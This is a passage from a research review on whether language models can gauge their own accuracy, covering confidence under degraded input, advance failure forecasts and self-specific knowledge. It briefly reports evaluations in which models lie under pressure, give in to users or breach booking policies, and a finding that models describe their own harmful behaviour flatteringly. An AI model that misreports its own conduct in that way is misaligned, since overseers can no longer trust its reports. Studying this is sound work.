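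Telling a model to take image quality into account did not help. When Fauzan and Surya asked for a low confidence number if the image was too unclear, the 2B model's stated confidence for images with the thickest fog was 96%, higher than with the ordinary request.

Adding a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better. The 2B model chose it for 1% of clear photographs, 44% at 15.6 metres and 85% at 7.8 metres, so it evidently had information about image quality that its stated confidence did not reflect. When the option was "I don't know", the model chose it for only 53% at 7.8 metres. The more effective wording names the condition, so the person writing the prompt has to anticipate what might go wrong. A model can also choose the option for other reasons. SmolVLM2 chose it for 96% of clear photographs, although it identified 85% of the objects correctly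 when it had to answer.

The form of the question also mattered. When asked whether the object in the box was, say, a bus, the models answered "no" to nearly everything in thick fog, and half of those answers were wrong. Yet the four models that were confident on clear photographs chose the "too unclear" option in at most 15% of cases at any level of fog. InternVL3.5-2B was an exception in that its stated confidence fell from 94% to 40% on these questions.

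A widely used set of image corruptions would not have revealed the problem. Fauzan and Surya estimated that its five fog severities correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, and all five models stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy in that range. Their figures in metres depend on an unverified estimate of distance, and the fog is simulated. They call for tests with larger models and measured distances.

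Confidence also responds weakly when inputs conflict rather than degrade. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models on video, sound and text that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced some or all of them with unrelated material. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that a model should abstain in about 98% of cases, yet average confidence stayed between roughly 60% and 100%. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on matching inputs from 90% to 96% but lowered its abstention rate on fully replaced ones from 81% to 51%.

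### Typing errors, noisy speech and other languages

Misspelled text can lower a model's accuracy. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typing errors in 5% of words reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions from 67% to 51% and GPT-4o mini's from 82% to 75%. Both models are old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

The effect on confidence depends on how the input is damaged. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in its whole answer over several passes, on mathematical word problems. Its confidence had an error-detection AUROC of 0.67 on clean text, 0.63 with common human misspellings and 0.58 with transposed characters. The misspellings left the numbers intact, so most problems remained solvable and accuracy was 77%, compared with 37% for transposed characters. As with the dark photographs, confidence became a worse guide to errors as the model made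 more of them.

Calibration fitted on clean input can still work when the damage is milder. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested models on 4,200 French texts, each with two altered versions. Heavier errors lowered both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities did not consistently degrade less. Temperatures fitted on clean text still worked on the altered versions, whereas Ferdous's temperature failed on the darkest photographs, where accuracy had collapsed.

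Two audits of models that choose from a fixed list of options found less alarming results with random errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), scrambling 20% of characters lowered a small model's accuracy by 10 points on one task but raised its calibration error by only 0.03, an increase that could be due to chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that random errors in English and Portuguese lowered one such model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Deliberately chosen errors did more harm to another model. A few of them could reverse a confident decision, and the model's original confidence did not indicate which decisions were easy to reverse.

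*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) tested the transcription model Whisper on recordings with added background noise. Confident errors became more common as the noise increased.

A model's calibration can also depend on the language of the question. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites Ahuja and colleagues (2022), who found worse calibration in languages with little training data and in those structurally distant from English. It also cites Yang and colleagues (2024), who found that calibrating on examples from several languages removed only part of the error. Software can usually identify a language, so a developer could set a separate confidence threshold for each one.

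### Long documents

Prompt length, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), is even easier to detect, but a user also needs to know how it affects accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured this effect in open-weight models, using documents generated from a database so that every question had a known answer. As prompts grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss in accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points.

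A model's score at one prompt length did not reliably predict its score at the next. GLM 4.7 lost 3 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then another 26 by 200,000. GLM 4.6 scored 93%, 86% and 38% at the same three lengths. Some of the loss occurs because longer prompts contain more documents to count or compare, which makes the questions harder. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% on questions that require combining documents, and from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document.

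Roig did not ask the models how confident they were or whether length would affect them. But the test included questions about people and things the documents never mentioned, which the models should have declined to answer. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. Most models invented more answers as the documents grew longer, although a few weak ones invented fewer.

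### Irrelevant text before a problem

Extra text can also raise confidence directly. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before difficult math problems. All five models they tested lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 points for gpt-oss-120b, and produced shorter reasoning.

The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from the reasoning that a sixth model, Qwen3-32B, had written for easier problems. They then asked the model to rate its confidence in each partial solution, with and without Shakespeare text before the problem, keeping the reasoning identical. The table shows the share of solutions that received the highest possible rating.

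| Reasoning shown and rating scale | No extra text | 128 extra tokens | 16,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete, ten verbal categories | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Nearly complete, number from 0 to 99 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| First half only, ten verbal categories | 38.0% | 50.3% | 57.8% |

With nearly complete reasoning, the model usually chose between the top two categories, which stand for probabilities of 80–90% and 90–100%. The jump from 62% to 90% therefore corresponds to a rise of only about three points in average confidence, if we take the middle of each range. Rodionov and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with whether the answers were right, and the accuracy losses were measured in other models. Still, irrelevant text gave the model no reason to become more confident.

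In several solutions, the model wrote that the play had nothing to do with the problem and carried on. It detected the extra text but did not allow for its effect. It also checked its work less when the text was present. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue the shortened reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the extra text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it.

Removing the irrelevant text improved accuracy more than asking the model to check again. Gemma 4 31B scored 67.0% on the difficult problems when Shakespeare's plays preceded them. Adding an instruction to check everything again raised the score to 68.3%, and also removing the plays raised it to 71.8%.

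### Asking before the input arrives

These studies all measured confidence after the model had received the degraded or lengthened input. None of them had a model predict which input conditions would lower its accuracy and then measured the effect. None of the image experiments included a current frontier model.

Much of the material for such a test already exists, because Ferdous's 19 conditions and Fauzan and Surya's levels of fog come with measured accuracies. A researcher could describe each condition to the same models in words, ask for an expected accuracy, and calculate the correlation and mean absolute error between the expected and measured accuracies across conditions. A model might predict that fog would lower its accuracy and still state 90% confidence when shown a foggy photograph, or it might predict no effect and then state lower confidence.

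## Can a language model say in advance which tasks it will fail?

Most language models are somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they will fail, but their predicted success rates are often far from the actual ones. Researchers have tested this on coding tasks and exam subjects, not on conditions such as fog or blur. An advance self-assessment is a model's prediction of how well it will do on a task or class of tasks, made before it attempts them. Several related experiments collected ratings only after the model had answered, so they are weaker evidence of whether it can warn people beforehand.

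### Ranking questions and ranking subjects

Suppose a model is right on 95% of history questions and 60% of physics questions. It has to rank subjects to warn that it is weaker at physics, and rank questions within physics to pick out which of its physics answers are wrong.

A model can know which subjects it is worse at without knowing which questions it will miss, and the reverse is also possible. If it states 95% for every history question and 60% for every physics question, it identifies the harder subject but not the errors within it, as the fog-aware signal did with bad weather. Another model might be less confident in its wrong answers than its right ones within each subject, yet have the same average confidence in both subjects. A model can rank questions using clues in the wording, such as an obscure name or a long calculation, but to rank subjects it needs some knowledge of how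 it performs over many questions. An AUROC calculated over mixed subjects measures the two abilities together, as it does for mixed weather.

### Forecasts for single coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested models' advance forecasts in three experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the task, but to give the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the same task in a separate run.

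The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in autumn 2025, about a year before the strongest models available in December 2026.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast could correct the overconfidence but would not fix a poor ranking. All the tasks involved Python, so the experiment did not test whether a model can predict that it will do worse in another field, such as chemistry.

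More capable Llama and GPT models did not make better forecasts. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to rank tasks by likelihood of success, measured by AUROC, appeared to improve. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. The results therefore don't show how well reasoning models forecast their success on such tasks in normal use.

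Ackerman found a clearer trend over time in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). He tested whether models could strategically use their confidence in their own answers, without asking them to state it as a number. The evidence that they could grew stronger among frontier models released since early 2024. Models may therefore be getting better at using their confidence even if the percentages they state are not improving.

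### What models learn from their failures

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 series of nine coding contracts. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts, solutions and results from the same series stayed in its context, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

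The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

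They earned more mainly by declining more contracts, and their AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks it is offered, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't, it earns an average of 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $0.30 = $0.20 per contract offered. A model that ranks tasks equally well but is overconfident enough to accept them all earns nothing on average.

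Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions matched the forecasts. If u(w) is the value a model places on having w dollars, it should be indifferent to a contract when its estimated chance of success p satisfies

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The threshold p is 50% for a model that values every dollar equally, while a threshold of 70% means that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as winning one. The models kept fairly consistently to a threshold, and all of them were risk-averse. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor results came mostly from overestimating their chance of success. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

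The choice of contracts made ranking easier than usual. Barkan and colleagues built the original set from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, leaving out the 676 on which the models differed. A model could do well on this set by judging how hard a task is for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026) found in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that the link between confidence and performance collapsed when they removed the questions on which all their models agreed.

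Barkan and colleagues add that more accurate self-knowledge could also make a misaligned or misused model more dangerous.

### Forecasts during longer work

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in existing software. Each of ten models could run up to 70 commands and estimated its chance of success after each one, so the first estimate came just after the work began. The researchers could include four reasoning models because a model can't complete such a task in its hidden reasoning.

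As they became more familiar with a task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Several of these models ranked tasks much better when they reviewed their work after submitting it. Most OpenAI models ranked tasks a little better as they progressed.

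Newer coding agents were also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three estimated higher rates, both before starting the tasks and after finishing them.

There is little evidence on whether people would do better at such long tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who found that models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones at least as well as people did, but the tasks in that study involved trivia and hand-drawn pictures.

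### Where confidence is most informative

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* asked 33 models to give an answer and a confidence together on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. It found that self-monitoring varies between subjects. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, averaged 0.75 in applied and professional subjects and about 0.66 in both formal reasoning and natural science. Because the models gave their confidence with the answer, these figures don't show how well they can predict failure in advance.

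Applied and professional subjects also had the lowest accuracy, at 83%, while the humanities had the highest, at 92%, so confidence was most useful for spotting errors in the group where the models made the most. But a model that ranks questions well within a group can't necessarily identify that group as a weak one. The averages also don't reliably describe individual models. When the questions were randomly split into halves, the median correlation between a model's pattern across subject groups in one half and its pattern in the other was only 0.16.

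AUROC can rise from one model generation to the next without any improvement in self-assessment. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77, up from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B, largely because it correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older model had got wrong with high confidence. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was almost as high as the older model's. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80, up from 0.71 for Opus 4.1. It corrected only 35% of the older model's confident errors, but its confidence in the remaining ones was 8 points lower, so its self-assessment did improve.

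Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, looked at internal confidence instead, in 224,000 answers to factual questions. The study used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well an observer tells two states apart. Here the two states are a right and a wrong answer, and the signal is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The main measure is the share of uncertainty about correctness that the signal removes:

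information share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall, 80% on the half of its answers it is more confident in and 40% on the other half. Knowing the model's confidence then reduces the uncertainty by about 13%.

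Science and technology had the lowest share for all four models that Cacioli tested, from 8% for Gemma 2 9B to 26% for the base version of Llama 3 8B. In popular culture the range was 27.5% to 34.5%. The margin was small for some models, such as Gemma, whose share was only half a point higher in geography than in science. The scoring was also imperfect. Cacioli corrected a program that had marked many long answers as wrong, but in a further check, about 18% of the answers it still rejected were right.

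Cacioli also varied the sampling temperature, one of the two settings that Doula and Mühlhäuser changed in their conformal tests. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but the information share varied by less than 3 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models. For the base version of Llama 3, it varied by 10 points, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. A higher temperature can make answers worse while leaving confidence equally good at ranking them. However, a confidence threshold chosen at one temperature may still accept more wrong answers at another.

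All four models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They are much less capable than current systems, and the results may not apply to much larger models.

### Difficulty ratings as forecasts

On average, language models' difficulty ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating exam questions they got wrong from those they got right. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on medical licensing questions, English reading questions and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They calculated how often a model gave a higher difficulty rating to a question it had answered wrongly than to one it had answered correctly. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random ratings. It averaged 0.56 overall and 0.54 to 0.60 on the four exams, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. The researchers calculated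 each AUROC within a single exam, so the test concerns ranking questions within a subject.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack insight into their own limits, but they asked the models how difficult each question would be for students, and they included the correct answer in the prompt. What is difficult for students can differ widely from what is difficult for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. On such an exam, even a model that knew exactly which questions students find hard would predict its own errors poorly from that knowledge. The low AUROC does show that developers can't use these ratings instead of asking a model about its own chances.

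### Asking about effort and ability

The wording of the question may matter in another way. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10. Three were about competence: the effort the task took, how well the model understood it, and its ability to do it. Three came from research on human emotion: pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals. The seventh was ordinary confidence.

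The researchers used 38 tasks, from chess puzzles and coding to translating proverbs. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while the three emotional ratings added little. Each model's best single rating raised AUROC over confidence alone by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results. Most of the analysis also pooled the tasks, so a rating could improve AUROC by distinguishing harder kinds of task from easier ones, without distinguishing right from wrong answers within a task.

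Effort was most often the best predictor of failure on reasoning tasks, while confidence or ability was most often the best on factual recall tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that recalling a wrong fact does not necessarily take more effort than recalling a right one. Failures were easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025.

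In one part of the study, the models considered one or more of the ratings before attempting hard questions and could then decline to answer. The table shows what percentage of the answers they gave were correct.

| Model | No option to decline | Option to decline | After considering confidence | After considering effort | After considering confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
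| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |

Some of these gains may come from declining more questions. A second score penalises a model both for missing its failures and for withholding right answers. Asking about effort instead of confidence raised this score from 0.49 to 0.59 for Claude, but only from 0.42 to 0.43 for GPT.

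### Forecasts for whole subjects

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to forecast their accuracy in each of 20 exam subjects, from anatomy to formal logic, which none of the experiments above did. It then compared the forecasts with each model's results in 50 sessions of up to 50 questions. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which others have since overtaken.

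Yin and colleagues measured the mean absolute error and the signed bias, which is positive for overestimates. They also calculated a "shape error" to check whether a model had its strong and weak subjects right, even if all its forecasts were too high or too low:

shape error = average of | (forecast − average forecast) − (result − average result) |

The table gives these measures in percentage points for five of the models.

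| Model | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Bias | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 14.2 | −5.9 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 25.8 | −22.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 68.4 | −68.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 20.3 | +0.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 33.0 | +25.1 | 25.4 |

All nine models with an accuracy above 90% underestimated their accuracy, whereas every model that Barkan and colleagues tested on coding overestimated it. Task difficulty may explain the difference. If forecasts vary less than accuracy does, they will tend to be too low on easy exams and too high on hard programming tasks.

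It is hard to tell from the shape errors whether the models know their weak subjects, because sessions averaged only two or three questions per subject. With three questions per subject, a model that was right 93% of the time in every subject and predicted exactly that would still have a shape error of about 11 points by chance, roughly the same as GPT-5.5's. The smaller shape errors of the stronger models may also be due to chance, which has less effect when accuracy is close to 100%.

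Yin and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy on four new questions in each subject, using six combinations of model and set-up. The models' own forecasts were more accurate than a single average for all subjects in only one of the six combinations, and results from four earlier questions per subject predicted better than that average in only two. Four questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely, so it remains unclear how well models can rank subjects. A stronger test would use hundreds of questions per subject and include subjects in which accuracy differs widely.

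All 18 models reproduced their accuracy in each subject when the researchers supplied the figures. Given a complete and correct record of 398 answers, GPT-5.5 estimated its accuracy by subject with an average error of 1.1 points, but the error rose to 28.5 points when 30% of the marks in that record were wrong. Only three of the 18 models made better forecasts after conversations with simulated users, whose feedback was sometimes wrong or missing, than with no history. A developer who wants a model to report its weak subjects would therefore do better to give it measured results than to let it infer those subjects from users' reactions.

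## Are a model's reports about itself or about AI systems in general?

The evidence so far suggests that models' reports about themselves are mostly about AI systems in general. A language model that reports being weaker at formal logic than at marketing may be right only because most language models share that weakness. The report still helps someone decide what to ask the model, but any other model could have given the same warning. It also doesn't identify weaknesses that this model has and others lack.

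Researchers test whether a model's reports are specific to itself by changing the predictor or the subject of the question. A model with privileged access to facts about itself should predict its own results better than another model with the same information.

### The case for privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about replies they had not yet given. For example, a model might normally continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". The researchers asked it what the second letter of its reply would be, and it had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Then they tested both on types of prompt that had not appeared in training.

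Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so more data would probably not have closed the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. Before this training, the models predicted themselves little better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

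In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its reply had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new reply 35% of the time and the old one 22% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of itself, it would have predicted the old reply more often than the new one.

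Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes its reply internally and then reports the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also limits what the result can show about whether models can report the conditions that lower their accuracy. Each question concerned one short reply, but to report that its accuracy is low in physics, a model would have to summarise many replies and identify which were wrong.

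### Predicting accuracy in 57 subjects

Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions about whole conditions. They used nine evaluations, each measuring how often a model does something under different conditions. One measured accuracy, and the others measured behaviour such as giving in to a user who disagrees, lying under pressure or breaking an airline's booking policy. They tested nine models and ran three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

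They compared each model's predictions about itself with three controls:

- the same model's answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general",
- the other models' predictions about themselves,
- the other models' measured results.

The accuracy evaluation, called Capability, used 20 multiple-choice questions from each of 57 exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar used 34 of the subjects to choose their prompts and the other 23 for the final test. In the simplest version, the model read a short description naming the subject and estimated how many out of 100 such questions it would get right. In a second version, it saw the 20 questions one at a time and estimated its chance of answering each correctly. The average of those 20 estimates was its prediction for the subject.

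The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across subjects, averaged over the models.

| What the predictor saw | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Average of other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the subject | +0.06 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| The exact questions | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |

The other models' measured accuracy, with no one asked to predict anything, correlated with the model's own at +0.83.

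Seeing the questions improved predictions a lot, but asking the model about itself added almost nothing. The +0.62 for the other models is somewhat inflated, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their random errors. Without averaging, a model's predictions correlated nearly as strongly with another model's accuracy (+0.40) as with its own (+0.43).

The +0.06 correlation reflects a different kind of failure. Given only a subject's name, the models could not identify which subjects are hard for AI systems in general, let alone for themselves. A model could have reached a correlation of about 0.83 without any insight into itself, by reporting the pattern of difficulty shared by all the models.

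### How much there was to know

Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much of the variation between subjects was specific to one model. Measured accuracy is noisy with only 20 questions per subject. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could expect is called the noise ceiling. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

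model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, a correlation of 0.83 under a ceiling of 0.85 leaves a share of about 5%.

On Capability, the estimated share was about 4%, so even a model that knew all its own peculiarities would have had little chance to show it. The small difference between +0.43 and +0.40 therefore doesn't establish that models lack such knowledge. The estimate also depends on which models are compared, since a model trained on unusual data might differ more from the rest.

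Self-knowledge could have made more difference in the other evaluations. In one, a model made decisions about loans, jobs and parole for people of different ages, races and genders, and 76% of the reliable variation in its bias was specific to that model. Predictions about itself and about AI agents in general again did equally well, with a correlation of +0.26 each. The variation in breaches of airline policy was the most model-specific, at about 97%. Models predicted these breaches better when asked about themselves (+0.11) than about AI agents in general (−0.09), but with only seven conditions the difference could easily be chance. Averaged over all nine evaluations, the correlation was +0.24 for the model itself and +0.28 for AI agents in general.

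One result is some evidence that models know something about themselves. The models' predictions about themselves had a partial correlation of +0.12 with their behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after controlling for the other models' results. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a model might produce this correlation by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

Six of the models also predicted one another's accuracy on the 34 subjects set aside for choosing prompts, and were told the name of the model they were predicting. When they were given only a description of the subject, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was +0.16 for a model predicting itself and +0.15 for a model predicting another. For predictions of Llama 3.3, the correlation was +0.07 when Llama 3.3 made them and between +0.29 and +0.50 when the other five models did.

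When the models saw the actual questions, they predicted their own accuracy better (a correlation of +0.41) than other models' (+0.21). But a model's predictions about another model fitted its own accuracy (+0.28) better than that model's. Reading a question probably starts the model working on an answer, and this affects its estimate whichever model it is asked about. This resembles the mechanism that Binder and colleagues proposed, except that it also affected predictions about other models. The effect was also fragile, since on the 23 test subjects the models' predictions fitted their own accuracy better than other models' by only 0.03.

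### A flattering shift

On Capability, asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general did raise their accuracy estimates, by an average of 7 percentage points when they saw only a description and 2 points when they saw the exact questions. With only a description, their estimates were 8 points below their actual accuracy when asked about themselves and 15 points below it when asked about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, their estimates were 7 points above their actual accuracy for themselves and 5 points above it for AI agents in general.

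On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the models instead gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 points when they saw a description and 9 points when they saw the exact material. In both cases the difference makes the model look better. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

For harmful behaviour, they recommend asking about AI agents in general, which removes much of the flattery without lowering the correlation. This advice doesn't fully apply to accuracy. When the models saw only a description, they underestimated accuracy both for themselves and for AI agents in general, and the more flattering estimates, those about themselves, were closer to the truth.

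### Larger models and further training

Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for simple self-reports was only 0.02 higher in the three frontier models than in the six smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Across the 12 entries, more accurate models tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries the trend could be due to chance. A modest improvement with scale is still possible. Reasoning improved the predictions of two of the three frontier models when they saw the exact questions, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

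Models also showed no sign of special access to themselves when given their own results in some subjects and asked to predict the rest. On Capability, the correlation was +0.10, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.19 with the same record. Across five evaluations, models predicted equally well from their own record and from another model's.

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They needed a trait that differs between models, so they chose the tendency to say yes. They asked questions in two forms, one where "yes" endorses a behaviour and one where "no" does. A model with a bias towards yes endorses the behaviour more often in the first form, and this gap varies in size between models. They trained each model on its own measured rates of answering yes, then tested it on 40 categories of question it had not seen in training.

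All four models got better at predicting their own gaps, but the training also changed the gaps. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was +0.76 before training. After training, its predictions matched its old gaps (+0.95) more closely than its new ones (+0.85). A developer could measure the new gaps and train again, but each round might change them further.

The training didn't help the models report which subjects they were weak in. The correlation between simple self-reports and accuracy fell from +0.23 to +0.20 for Gemma 4 31B and from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Self-reports did improve on the test of demographic bias, but partly because the models' behaviour became more like that of other models and so easier for anyone to predict.

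Blandfort and Pawar also trained three of these models, and a smaller Qwen model, using a method like that of Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46% to 74% at predicting properties of single replies, but the correlation for its self-reports across conditions rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that a model forms a single reply internally as it processes the prompt, so training can teach it to report that reply. The model may not represent a rate over many situations while processing one prompt, in which case it can only memorise the figure. If they are right, the evidence for privileged access applies to single replies and gives little reason to expect accurate reports about whole conditions.

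### Predictors that don't ask the model

If models mostly share the same weak subjects, users could get forecasts of a model's errors from a separate predictor instead of the model itself. These forecasts may be more useful than a few extra points of average accuracy. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other does better on average but fails at random. They argue that the first is safer because people know when to take over.

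Pacchiardi and colleagues tested assessors, which are programs that forecast from a question alone whether a given model will answer it correctly. They built 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models and trained them on the models' past results on a difficult exam. Most were close to chance on new questions from the same exam, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The assessors did worse on a different set of questions. The researchers say one limit on assessors is that models behave inconsistently. Rewording a prompt can change the result, and a model that solves hard problems may fail easy ones of the same kind.

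Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had more success in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing what each question demands. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales covered abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as social science, and features such as how unusual the question is. They then trained an assessor on a model's past results to learn which levels of demand the model could handle.

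Averaged over 15 models, the AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the assessor's training and 0.75 on whole sets of tests left out. The assessor's probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of 1 to 4 percentage points. These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.7 from PredictaBoard, because the questions came from 63 tasks of very different difficulty and telling hard tasks from easy ones raises AUROC. However, an assessor needs that same ability to report which conditions lower a model's accuracy.

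The demand scales can also explain why a model is likely to fail a question. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is well above the model's ability. If that scale is quantitative reasoning, a developer can warn users in advance about questions with heavy quantitative demands.

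Neither project compared its assessors with the models' own forecasts on the same questions. The most direct comparison is still the one from Capability, where other models' results reached +0.83 and the model's own predictions +0.43. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast success on single questions and compared their accuracy. Llama 3 70B's forecasts of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. This tie is weak evidence by itself, since Llama got about 78% of such questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

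### What an outside predictor misses

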